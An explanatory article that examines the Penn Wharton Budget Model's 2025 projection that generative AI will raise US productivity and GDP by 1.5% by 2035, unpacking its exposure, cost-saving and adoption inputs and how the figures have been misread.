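# The Penn Wharton Budget Model's 2025 projection of generative AI's effect on US productivity and GDP

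## What the projection says and how it was presented

The Penn Wharton Budget Model (PWBM), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, estimates the costs and economic effects of public policies. In September 2025 it published a projection of how generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, will affect US productivity over the following fifty years. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), Alex Arnon projects that productivity will be 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would be if generative AI did not exist.

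PWBM dates from 2016, and the news site Improve the News describes it as nonpartisan. Most of its work is fiscal. In the same month as the AI brief, it also posted estimates of tariff revenue and of the cost of a pandemic-era tax credit (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025). Arnon is the group's director of policy analysis, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online business journal. He produced the brief under the direction of Kent Smetters, PWBM's faculty director and a Wharton professor of business economics and public policy. Vidisha Chowdhury, a data analyst, assisted with the research.

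### Levels and growth rates

"Productivity" in the brief means total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. News reports more often quote labor productivity, or output per hour worked. RAND splits labor productivity growth into improvements in the quality of labor, more capital per worker, and TFP, which is the remainder. Suppose an insurer buys its clerks faster computers and they process more claims. Labor productivity rises, but at least some of the rise comes from the extra capital. If the same clerks process more claims on the same computers because a language model drafts their letters, TFP rises. The brief applies one set of percentages to both TFP and GDP, a simplification that matters when comparing the result with other estimates.

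The projection includes two kinds of numbers that are easy to confuse. A growth effect is how many percentage points AI adds to a single year's growth rate. A level effect is how much larger output is in a given year than it would have been without AI, in percent.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and grows by 1.8% a year, the average rate that the Congressional Budget Office projects for 2027 to 2036 in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026). If AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth for one year, output ends that year at 102.0 instead of 101.8. If growth then returns to 1.8%, output stays about 0.2% above its old path permanently. AI's boost to yearly growth can therefore fade while the gain in output lasts.

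If GDP starts at 100 and grows 1.8% a year, it reaches 119.5 after ten years without AI. The projected 1.5% increase from AI raises that to 121.3, equivalent to growth of about 1.95% a year. GDP reaches 121.3 about ten months earlier than it would have without AI.

Arnon gives figures of both kinds, though not for the same years:

| Year | Added to that year's TFP growth (percentage points) | TFP and GDP compared with the no-AI path |
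|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 | – |
| 2027 | 0.09 | – |
| 2030 | 0.18 | – |
| 2032 | about 0.2 (the peak) | – |
| 2035 | – | 1.5% higher |
| End of the 2030s | about 0.1 | – |
| 2055 | – | nearly 3% higher |
| 2075 | – | 3.7% higher |
| Long run | a little under 0.04 | – |

The yearly contribution peaks in 2032, which Arnon attributes to firms having fewer profitable uses of AI left to adopt by then. The small permanent contribution comes from a sectoral shift, a change in industries' shares of the economy.

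The level effects in one column are the running total of the yearly contributions in the other. Interpolating linearly between the published yearly figures and adding up the years from 2025 to 2035 gives almost exactly 1.5 points. This sum is a reconstruction and does not appear in the brief. Between 2055 and 2075, the level effect grows by more than 0.7 points, or a little under 0.04 points a year, which matches the long-run figure. Anyone who doubts the levels therefore has to doubt the yearly path or the inputs behind it.

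A 1.5% gain in 2035 GDP would be about $670 billion. PWBM gives no dollar figure for GDP, so this too is an estimate reconstructed from other numbers, in this case CBO's. CBO projects a 2036 federal deficit of $3.1 trillion, or 6.7% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $46 trillion. Its budget figures for 2026 imply a GDP of about $32 trillion. Steady growth between the two puts 2035 GDP at roughly $44.5 trillion. The $670 billion is in 2035 dollars, which include a decade of inflation. The same percentage of the 2026 economy is about $480 billion. Both figures are gains in one year's output, not a total for the decade.

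CBO's projection already assumes faster productivity growth as businesses adopt generative AI. That adjustment adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, according to a memo from Third Way, a Washington think tank. Removing it would lower the dollar figure by less than $10 billion. The adjustment also means that adding PWBM's 1.5% to CBO's forecast would count part of the gain twice.

### How PWBM presented the result

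The brief opens with a summary that begins, "We estimate that AI will increase productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035", and then gives the figures for 2055 and 2075. None of these estimates comes with a range. The Penn Wharton Budget Model led its announcement on the social network Bluesky with the same sentence.

Arnon warns near the top, in the fourth of five key points, that the projections rest on limited data about AI's early effects and that new data or developments in the technology could change them significantly. He doesn't say by how much, or in which direction a change is more likely. The only alternative result is in the appendix, where a broader definition of the work open to AI raises the gain by 2075 from 3.7% to 4.4%. This tests only one input, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty of the whole projection. Giving the 2075 figure to a decimal place makes it look much more certain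 than two or three years of data on generative AI can justify.

Unlike the brief, CBO's slides give a range for real GDP growth in 2026, from 0.5% to 3.9%, with about a two-thirds chance that the true figure falls inside it. The range covers total growth, not just AI's part in it, so it can't stand in for the one missing from the brief. But it is 3.4 percentage points wide, while PWBM projects that AI will add 0.2 points in its best year. Even if PWBM is exactly right, no one will be able to pick the effect out of a single year's GDP figure.

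Arnon concludes in the body of the brief that AI will have a "material but not transformative" effect on the economy "under current evidence". Retellings tend to omit the second phrase, though it matters as much as the first.

Smetters did most of the public explaining. On Wharton's podcast *This Week in Business*, which Knowledge at Wharton wrote up, he cited the estimate that AI could substantially affect about 40% of the economy and called this "not a small impact by any measure". He added that the exposed jobs would not necessarily disappear and might become more productive. But, citing Arnon, he compared AI's effect across occupations to email's effect on how people communicate, and said, "It's not electricity, it's not refrigeration — it's not that transformative."

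The calculation gives this comparison less support than it seems to. Refrigeration and electricity mattered largely because they made new products possible. Arnon lists new products, new kinds of work and AI's effect on innovation among the things his analysis leaves out. A method that omits those channels could hardly have found an effect as large as electricity's, even if AI will have one. The brief supports the narrower claim that if AI mainly makes existing tasks cheaper, the gain is closer to email's under Arnon's assumptions.

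On 18 September 2025, ten days after the brief came out, Smetters discussed it on the radio program and podcast of the Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns for smaller federal deficits. In the Concord Coalition's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he says the figures apply to "the type of AI that is very prevalent right now". This condition is usefully narrower than anything in the summary sentence, though the brief does allow for some improvement in the tools over the coming decades.

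His main message in both places was about the federal debt. On the Wharton podcast, he said some policymakers believe that AI frees them from fiscal responsibility, and he answered, "That's simply not true. We're not even close." He told the Concord Coalition that the idea that AI alone would fix the budget was "just completely wrong", and cited PWBM's very preliminary estimate of $400 billion in savings over ten years.

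His view was the same the following winter. Reuters' *What AI windfall?* (2026), an analysis that The News also ran, reported in February 2026 that he expected only a tiny effect on US debt in a decade. He reasoned that even faster growth than he projects would do little to hold down spending on Social Security, about a fifth of federal spending, because the program ties benefits to average wages. If AI makes workers more productive and their pay rises, benefits rise too. This argument is stronger than the comparison with refrigeration because it doesn't depend on the 1.5% being right.

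### Where readers can go wrong

Economists usually quote productivity as a yearly growth rate, so someone who reads only the summary sentence can easily mistake the 1.5% for one. If AI added 1.5 percentage points to growth every year, output after ten years would be about 16% higher than without AI, more than ten times the gain PWBM projects.

Fortune (2026) quoted PWBM's 1.5% correctly, with the words "over the next decade", but made it easy to mistake for a yearly rate. Its article on AI and government debt listed the figure first among forecasts from "the optimists", followed by a Goldman Sachs figure of up to three percentage points every year. A few lines later, it gave a figure of 1.5% annually from the ratings agency Moody's, without pointing out the difference between this yearly rate and PWBM's ten-year total. The "optimists" label also fits PWBM poorly, since its director had spent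 months telling people not to count on AI.

A table in *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), from the asset manager Apollo's Apollo Academy, presents the same figures better. It lists the yearly gain, 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points at the peak, and the cumulative level, 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055, in separate columns. But it wrongly gives PWBM's horizon as 10 to 20 years, although 2055 is 30 years after the brief.

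PWBM's 3.7% for 2075 is how much larger it projects GDP to be with generative AI than without it. Out of context, the figure could be mistaken for total economic growth, which would mean half a century of near-stagnation. At the 1.8% a year that CBO expects, the economy grows by 3.7% in about two years. If that rate held for fifty years (an illustration, since the CBO projection stops in 2036), output would reach 2.44 times its starting level without generative AI and 2.53 times with it.

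The brief's title specifies generative AI, and Arnon explains in the first footnote that he writes "AI" for convenience and that the analysis covers only generative tools such as large language models. The summary sentence, which is the one that gets quoted, uses just "AI". The calculation leaves out driverless cars, factory robots and older software that detects fraud or predicts demand. So 1.5% is not an estimate for everything that people now call AI, and someone can expect large gains from robots without contradicting PWBM.

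Arnon wrote that PWBM would update the projections as more data came in and was still working on the budget estimate. As of early December 2026, neither a revised projection nor a fuller budget estimate seems to have appeared. PWBM's site has carried the brief at two addresses, and both copies have the same figures and the same wrong chart reference in the passage on the rise and fall of the yearly gain. Third Way's June 2026 memo on AI and the federal budget still cited the PWBM brief of 8 September 2025.

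## How the size of the gain is calculated

The projected gain is the product of four numbers. Arnon takes the formula from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which the MIT economist first circulated in 2024:

> Long-run TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × profitable share × labor cost savings × labor's share of income from exposed tasks

Exposed tasks are those that generative AI could do or speed up. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks for which using AI is worth its cost. Labor cost savings are the percentage fall in a task's labor cost once AI is in use. The formula's last term accounts for AI saving on wages but not on the rent and equipment the task also needs. Multiplying the terms gives the gain once every profitable use is in place. For earlier years, Arnon scales this gain down by an adoption rate.

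The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, published in 1978. When an activity gets cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly the percentage saved times the activity's share of GDP. Suppose trucking makes up 2% of GDP and better engines cut its costs by 10%. The same freight now takes 10% fewer resources, and the freed resources can produce other things worth about 0.2% of GDP. Even a large saving on a small activity therefore raises overall productivity only slightly. The theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes in an economy where prices roughly reflect costs.

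### Exposure

Arnon starts from the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), for which human raters and GPT-4 judged how far a language model could help with work tasks. The tasks came from a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Arnon uses a five-step scale, introduced in the study's 2024 version, that sorts tasks by how much of each one AI could complete at high quality.

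The table shows the weight each approach gives to a task in each category. The last column describes an invented occupation, a claims handler with ten equally important tasks.

| Category | Share of the task AI could do | Eloundou and colleagues' score | Acemoglu's weight | PWBM's weight | PWBM's expanded weight | Tasks in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
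| T1 | under 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| T2 | 50–90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3 |
| T3 | 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| T4 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exposure of the example | | 37.5% | 17.5% | 40.5% | 45.5% | |

Under PWBM's weights, the three T2 tasks contribute 2.1, the T3 task 0.95 and the T4 task 1, for a total of 4.05 out of 10, or 40.5%. Acemoglu counts only the T3 and T4 tasks, which total 1.75 out of 10 under his weights, or 17.5%. The T2 tasks account for 21 of the 23 percentage points between the two scores.

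The same disagreement is most of the reason Arnon finds 40% of the economy exposed and Acemoglu finds 20%. Both count a task as exposed if AI could do more than half of it. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu read the T2 score of 0.5 to mean AI could do exactly 50% of the task, so he left the category out. But the category is defined as 50% to 90%, so Arnon's reading seems better. His weight of 0.7 is only the midpoint of that range, and he notes that the exact bounds aren't clear from the original study. The choice of weight has little effect on the result, because using Eloundou and colleagues' own scores as weights gives 38%.

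Arnon also tried the expanded weights, which give some credit for tasks where AI could do less than half the work. This broader definition produces the 4.4% gain by 2075. It raises exposure from 40% to 48%, an increase of about a fifth. The gain rises by about the same proportion because the formula only multiplies its inputs, so readers can scale the result in the same way for any other exposure figure.

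Three of the brief's percentages describe different things:

- 42% of jobs are exposed, meaning that AI could do at least half of the activities in them.
- 40% of labor income is exposed, after weighting each occupation by its pay and by how much of its work AI could do. Arnon assumes that the same share of GDP is exposed.
- Just under 10% of GDP is what he expects AI to affect, because he thinks using it will pay for only 23% of exposed tasks.

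Smetters' line about AI affecting 40% of the economy uses the second number. The gain depends on the third.

Exposure is highest in office and administrative support, at 75.5% of tasks, and lowest in building and grounds cleaning and maintenance, at 2.6%. Computer and mathematical occupations are at 62.6% and construction at 8.9%. Exposure generally rises with pay until somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentiles, then falls sharply for the highest earners, who include executives, athletes and medical specialists.

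All of this describes the AI of 2023. Eloundou and colleagues told raters to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no facts from the past year unless the user supplied them. They also allowed for software that others might build on top of the model. In the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, a language model with a simple interface could affect over half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs. Including likely software raises that share to just over 46%.

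By late 2026 much of that software exists, and the leading models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), a post from an AI company, cites an index that puts the improvement since the rated model at about 26 percentage points. The index measures capability, so this doesn't mean exposure rose by 26 points, since a better chatbot still can't do physical tasks such as mowing a lawn. But Arnon never moves a task into a higher category as AI improves, so exposure in his projection grows only because exposed industries grow faster than others. If the claims handler's two T1 tasks became T2 tasks, the occupation's score would rise from 40.5% to 54.5%.

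The ratings were also uncertain when they were new. Human raters and GPT-4 chose the same label about two-thirds of the time on the study's main scale, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters didn't come from a wide range of occupations. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes later work by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico, who found that exposure scores made with language models depend substantially on which model does the rating. The 40% is probably too low for the AI of 2026, but finding out by how much would require rating the tasks again.

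### The profitable share

The 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer vision, not language models. The researchers identified 420 tasks that consist of looking at something, such as checking products for damage or reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years. They then compared that cost with the wages the system would save.

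A study of computer vision gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes up about 6% of their work, so a camera system that did it could save $14,000 a year. Under the study's standard assumptions, the system would cost about $1.8 million to set up and $243,000 a year to maintain, far more than it would save, so the bakery would leave the checking to its bakers. Across all US businesses outside farming, the vision tasks that would be cost-effective to automate account for 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

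Those tasks account for only 1.6% of US pay, and Arnon applies the result to tasks that account for 40%. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that computer vision results can be used for language models because computer vision has a longer history and better cost estimates, and the two technologies are similar enough to have similar economic effects. For both, the expensive part is fitting a general system to a particular business.

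This is convincing for some uses. A hospital that wants AI to draft discharge notes from its own records has to connect the system, test it and supervise it. An accountant who pastes a letter into a chatbot has almost none of those costs, and few vision systems in 2024 could be used that easily. The studies also count different things. Svanberg and colleagues considered only systems good enough to replace a person on a task, while Arnon's definition of automation includes tools that only help people work faster, and most of his evidence on savings is about such tools.

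Counting partial help doesn't necessarily raise the estimate, though. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team including four of the earlier study's researchers, allows for firms automating part of a vision task and leaving the rest to a worker. Only about 11% of the pay for those tasks was worth automating when each firm built its own system. The percentage rose sharply when all firms could use the same system, which is closer to how companies buy language models.

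Prices have also fallen sharply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, the yearly decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

General models weaken the case for the 23% estimate because they can do many tasks with no custom system. Cheaper computing matters less, since the price of computing was never the main obstacle in Svanberg and colleagues' model. Changing that price alone made little difference. Even when they assumed free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the profitable share rose only to 49%, because too many tasks were spread thinly across small firms. Cheaper AI also doesn't remove the cost of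 checking its work or changing how an office runs.

Arnon partly allows for this by projecting that the share of GDP affected by AI will grow from just under 10% to about 15% over two decades. He attributes the growth partly to exposed industries growing faster and partly to more tasks becoming worth automating, but doesn't separate the two effects. He also writes that 23% of exposed tasks will "eventually" be automated, which is hard to reconcile with a rising share. If exposure stayed at 40%, the profitable share would have to reach 37.5% for AI to affect 15% of GDP. That is a reasonable guess for language models, but the brief has no evidence on them to support it, and the profitable share is the weakest of the four inputs.

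### Labor cost savings

For the savings on each task, Arnon averages seven studies and gets about 25%.

Five of the studies measured how fast or how much people worked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service agents completed 14% more tasks when their employer introduced an AI assistant. Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase among software developers who had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants given GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. In two other experiments, Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on short writing assignments by 40%, and Peng and colleagues found that Copilot cut the time for a JavaScript exercise by 56%. Arnon lists these last two figures as increases in speed, but they are reductions in time.

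The remaining two studies are about hiring. Jabarian and Henkel found that job starts and retention both rose by 17% to 18% when an AI voice agent conducted job interviews. Wiles and colleagues found that algorithmic help with résumés made applicants 8% more likely to get hired. Neither result is a saving in labor cost, and an applicant with a better résumé may take the job from someone else.

Averaging the first result Arnon lists for each study gives 24.7%, which is presumably where the 25% comes from. Without the hiring studies, the average is 29.6%. Some of the other results need adjusting downward, because a worker who completes 26% more tasks in the same time cuts the labor cost of each task by only 21%. With that correction, the five remaining studies average about 28%. These averages are reconstructions, but they suggest that the flaws in the list roughly cancel out.

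Gains on tasks that researchers chose may not carry over to ordinary work. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

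METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI sped programmers up instead. Programmers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Many programmers had also become unwilling to work without AI, and some held back the tasks where they expected it to help most, so METR concluded that the data probably understated the gain. Together, the trials suggest that 25% was too high for expert programmers in early 2025 but may have been about right by the end of that year.

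Arnon assumes that labor savings will grow from 25% to 40% "over the coming decades". *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a set of experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, suggests that this could be much too slow. People with AI were already 81% more productive than people without it, which is equivalent to a labor saving of 45%. This figure comes from selected tasks in an experiment, so it isn't an average for all exposed work, but the same is true of several studies behind the 25%.

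The paper then misapplies Acemoglu's formula to its results. It projects that AI will make workers 175% more productive by the middle of the decade, and multiplies that by 19.9% of tasks and a labor share of 57% to get a gain of about 20% in ten years. But the formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%, and a 175% productivity increase is a saving of about 64%. Using 64% reduces the gain to about 7%. The calculation also omits the share of those tasks on which AI is profitable to use, and including Acemoglu's estimate of 23% reduces the gain to less than 2%. Even large savings on individual tasks produce a modest total if firms find AI worth using on only a small part of the economy.

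### Multiplying the inputs

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists all four of Acemoglu's inputs. The PWBM brief doesn't give the labor share it used, so the PWBM columns below use Acemoglu's 53.5%. The results in those columns are therefore not PWBM's own figures.

| | Acemoglu | PWBM, starting values | PWBM, later values |
|---|---|---|---|
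| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 40% | not given |
| Profitable share | 23% | 23% | not given |
| Share of GDP affected | 4.6% | 9.2% | 15% |
| Labor cost savings | 27% | 25% | 40% |
| Labor's share of income | 53.5% | 53.5% (borrowed) | 53.5% (borrowed) |
| Long-run TFP gain | 0.66% | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Under PWBM's starting values, $40 of every $100 of GDP comes from tasks exposed to AI, including $9.20 from tasks where AI is worth using. About $4.90 of that $9.20 pays for labor. AI saves a quarter of that labor cost, or roughly $1.20.

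PWBM's starting result is nearly twice Acemoglu's. The whole difference comes from exposure, since Acemoglu's savings figure is slightly higher than PWBM's. His figure matches the average of only two of the seven studies, the 14% for customer service and the 40% for writing.

The 1.2% is also less than the 1.5% that PWBM projects for 2035, even though the 1.2% assumes that firms have already adopted every profitable use of AI. With this labor share, today's evidence alone can't account for the 1.5%, so some of the expected improvement in AI, or growth in the range of tasks where it is profitable, has to occur within the first decade. Reaching 1.5% without either would require a labor share of about 65% and complete adoption by 2035.

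The long-run projection depends even more on improvement. Increasing the affected share of GDP from 9.2% to 15% and the savings from 25% to 40% raises the result from 1.2% to 3.2%, so these two increases account for more than 60% of the long-run gain. Arnon gives reasons to expect both but doesn't show how he arrived at 15% or 40%. The 3.2% is close to his projection of nearly 3% by 2055 but below the 3.7% for 2075, which also includes growth from the sectoral shift and may reflect a different labor share. With a labor share of 60%, for instance, the same values would give 3.6%.

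Changing the profitable share could change the result just as much. With Svanberg and colleagues' highest figure, 49%, PWBM's starting values would give 2.6% instead of 1.2%. With the 11% that Li and colleagues found for firms building their own systems, they would give 0.6%, slightly less than Acemoglu's estimate. Both figures come from research on computer vision. An equally careful study of what it costs firms to use language models would improve the projection more than another study of how fast people write with ChatGPT.

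## Why the yearly gain peaks in 2032 and then fades

The timing of the gain depends on the adoption rate, which PWBM adds to Acemoglu's formula. The adoption rate is the fraction of profitable AI uses already in place in a given year. If the long-run gain is 3% and the adoption rate is 20%, TFP is 0.6% higher than it would be without AI.

### From an adoption curve to a hump

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain. For example, a hypothetical technology that raises output by 2% once everyone has it might reach adoption rates of 5%, 15%, 35%, 65%, 85%, 95% and 100% over seven years. It would add 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points to growth in those years.

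The technology's yearly addition to growth depends on how much adoption rises that year, so it is largest in the fourth year, when adoption rises the most. In the eighth year everyone already uses the technology, so it adds nothing to growth. Output stays 2% higher because its level depends on total adoption.

Arnon expects generative AI, unlike this example, to improve as it spreads. Firms that already use it then gain more, which adds some growth on top of new adoption and delays the peak slightly.

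### The four older technologies

To project the curve, Arnon combines the workplace adoption of PCs, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones. He counts years from the first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the Netscape browser in 1995, Amazon's S3 storage service in 2006 and the iPhone in 2007. He then extracts their shared time pattern and extends it to 35 years after launch. For generative AI, he counts from ChatGPT's launch in 2022, so the curve runs to 2057. Arnon assumes that businesses will have almost fully absorbed generative AI by about 2040.

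The four series measure adoption differently. The PC and internet series track the share of workers who use the technology at work, while the cloud computing series tracks the share of employment at firms that use it. For smartphones, Arnon counts an industry as an adopter once at least 2% of its job postings mention them. The cloud series has only two points. Only the PC series extends past year 16, and it ends at year 22, so no data cover the last 13 years of the curve. Those years have little effect on the projection because most of the gain arrives earlier.

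A bigger problem is that growth in PC use slowed early. About 25% of workers used a PC three years after IBM launched its model. That share rose by 12 points over the next five years, 9 over the following four, and 4 over the four after that. If profitable uses of AI spread in the same way, the yearly gain would be largest soon after 2022 and would be shrinking well before 2032. PC use had also reached only 56% of workers by year 22, whereas the formula's adoption rate has to approach 100%.

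Arnon therefore presumably rescaled or delayed the curve, but the brief doesn't explain how. He expects a slow start because most businesses have yet to deploy AI tools and gain experience with them. This is plausible, since people can start using a chatbot long before their employer changes how it operates. But it means the 2032 peak is based more on a judgment about businesses than on a pattern in the historical data.

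### The path year by year

An earlier web copy of the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* includes the yearly figures behind its chart, from 2025 to 2060. The table adds up these figures. The running totals and the adoption rates are reconstructions.

| Year | Added to that year's TFP growth (percentage points) | Running total (%) | Implied adoption rate |
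|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2026 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 2028 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 19% |
| 2030 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 38% |
| 2032 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 58% |
| 2035 | 0.17 | 1.54 | 79% |
| 2040 | 0.09 | 2.18 | 92% |
| 2045 | 0.05 | 2.47 | – |
| 2055 | 0.04 | 2.91 | – |
| 2075 | 0.04 (2060 figure, held constant) | 3.68 | – |

The implied adoption rate in a given year is the running total of yearly gains divided by the gain that full adoption would bring that year. Calculating it requires some guesses about how quickly AI improves. This estimate assumes that the share of GDP affected grows steadily from 9.2% to 15% by 2045 and that labor cost savings grow from 25% to 40% by 2055. It uses Acemoglu's figure of 53.5% for labor's share of income. Adoption then follows an S-curve and reaches 92% in 2040, which fits Arnon's phrase "almost fully". New adoption peaks in about 2030, at roughly 10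 percentage points a year. The contribution to growth peaks two years later because AI keeps improving.

More than half of the gain projected for 2055 is in place by 2035. After 2055, nearly all of the increase comes from the small, lasting boost to growth. The yearly figures fit this, since they stop falling in 2058, the year after the adoption curve ends, and then rise slightly.

### The lift that never fades

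Arnon attributes the lasting lift to a sectoral shift: the industries most exposed to AI also have faster trend TFP growth, and he writes that AI will make them a larger part of the economy. Their faster growth then counts for more in the average. The brief gives no growth rates by industry, but to illustrate with invented ones, suppose TFP grows by 2% a year in exposed industries and 0.5% elsewhere. If exposed industries make up 40% of the economy, the average is 1.10%. If AI raises their share to 42.5%, the average becomes about 1.14%, a lift close to the one Arnon projects.

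Even a small permanent increase in growth keeps widening the gap between the paths with and without AI. At this rate, the 3.7% gain of 2075 would double in a little under a century without further AI adoption.

The economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that shifts between industries tend to slow growth instead. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. As this happens across many services, spending and workers move toward industries where productivity grows slowly, and average growth falls.

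Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides showed in *Structural Change in a Multisector Model of Growth* (2007) that this depends on how strongly buyers respond when one industry's output becomes cheaper relative to another's. If the price of legal work halves, clients must buy more than twice as much for the industry's share of spending to grow. If they buy only 50% more, their spending falls by a quarter. Ngai and Pissarides also found that when buyers respond weakly, workers leave the fast-improving industries. Farms, for example, produce far more food than they once did with a much smaller share of the workforce.

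Hulten's theorem weights industries by what people spend on their output, so producing more legal documents at lower prices isn't enough to create the lift. Arnon notes that exposed industries such as software development and professional services have long grown faster than the rest of the economy. Lower prices could plausibly bring in many more customers for software, but this is much less plausible for insurance claims or payroll, and office and administrative work is the most exposed category. The lift could therefore be zero or negative.

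The lift after 2057 mainly affects the 2075 figure. Without it, the gain would stay at about 3.0% instead of reaching 3.7%. If it became a drag of the same size, the gain would fall to about 2.3% by 2075. These alternatives are reconstructed from the chart data, and neither would change the 2035 figure.

### How many people and businesses use AI

Arnon starts from an estimate that 26.4% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) made this estimate in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* by combining two national surveys. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* now puts use at 33% and 31% in the two quarters those surveys covered, rising to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. Generative AI reached that share of workers in less than four years, while PCs took about 12.

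In the latest round, from August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey's results, shows 40.5% of workers using generative AI for work, down from 45%. But it gives about 44% where it compares AI with PCs, so the fall may not be real. Other surveys disagree about the trend. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, Hartley and colleagues found use at work decreasing while Gallup found it rising.

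The share of employees who use AI depends heavily on the definition of a user. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance.

Figures for businesses are lower. Just over 21% used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data reported by TechInformed, a trade news site. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its workforce. The second figure is higher because large firms use AI more. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025. It now asks about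 AI in any business function, not only in "producing goods or services".

### Why users aren't the adoption rate

The adoption rate in PWBM's formula is the share of profitable uses of AI that are already in place, which none of these figures measures. In an office of ten clerks, for example, AI might be worth using for two of each clerk's ten tasks. If five clerks each use it for one of those two tasks, half the staff are users, but only 5 of the 20 profitable uses are in place, so the adoption rate is 25%. A survey of employers would count the office as one business that uses AI.

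Actual use follows this pattern. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. About 81% of computer programmers used AI for work. Yet no task had an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks exceeded 50%. Users in the same occupation often apply AI to different parts of the job.

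Hours are closer to what the formula requires. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, workers used generative AI during 6.3% of their hours and said it saved them 2.2% of their hours. Without AI, then, the assisted work would have taken 8.5% of hours, so AI cut the time by about 26%, close to the 25% saving that Arnon assumes.

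The same answers fit his timeline badly. With labor's share of income at 53.5%, saving 2.2% of hours is worth about 1.2% of GDP. That equals the entire long-run gain calculated from PWBM's starting values and is about twenty times the 0.06% gain implied by the chart data for the end of 2026. Bick and colleagues made a similar calculation with a standard production model and their late-2024 data, and found a potential productivity gain of 1.1%.

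The workers may well have overestimated the time they saved. They had to estimate how long a week's work would have taken without AI, and METR's programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Saved time also doesn't always become output, since someone who finishes a report an hour early may just have an easier afternoon. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the effects on aggregate productivity have been small so far. But Arnon's projection for the early years is probably too low, because if even a tenth of the reported savings became output, the gain would already be about 0.12%, twice what he projects for the end of 2026.

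People who already use AI may also use it more, even if few others start. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning to use it takes a one-time effort. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. These figures include use outside work, so they are only indirect evidence about businesses.

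### What faster adoption would change

If firms adopted AI twice as fast from 2025 onward as the reconstructed adoption rates imply, while the technology improved at the pace Arnon expects, the yearly gain would peak at about 0.3 percentage points in 2028 instead of 0.2 in 2032. Output in 2035 would be about 1.8% above the no-AI path instead of 1.5%. By 2040 the difference between the two scenarios would almost disappear, because adoption would be nearly complete in both.

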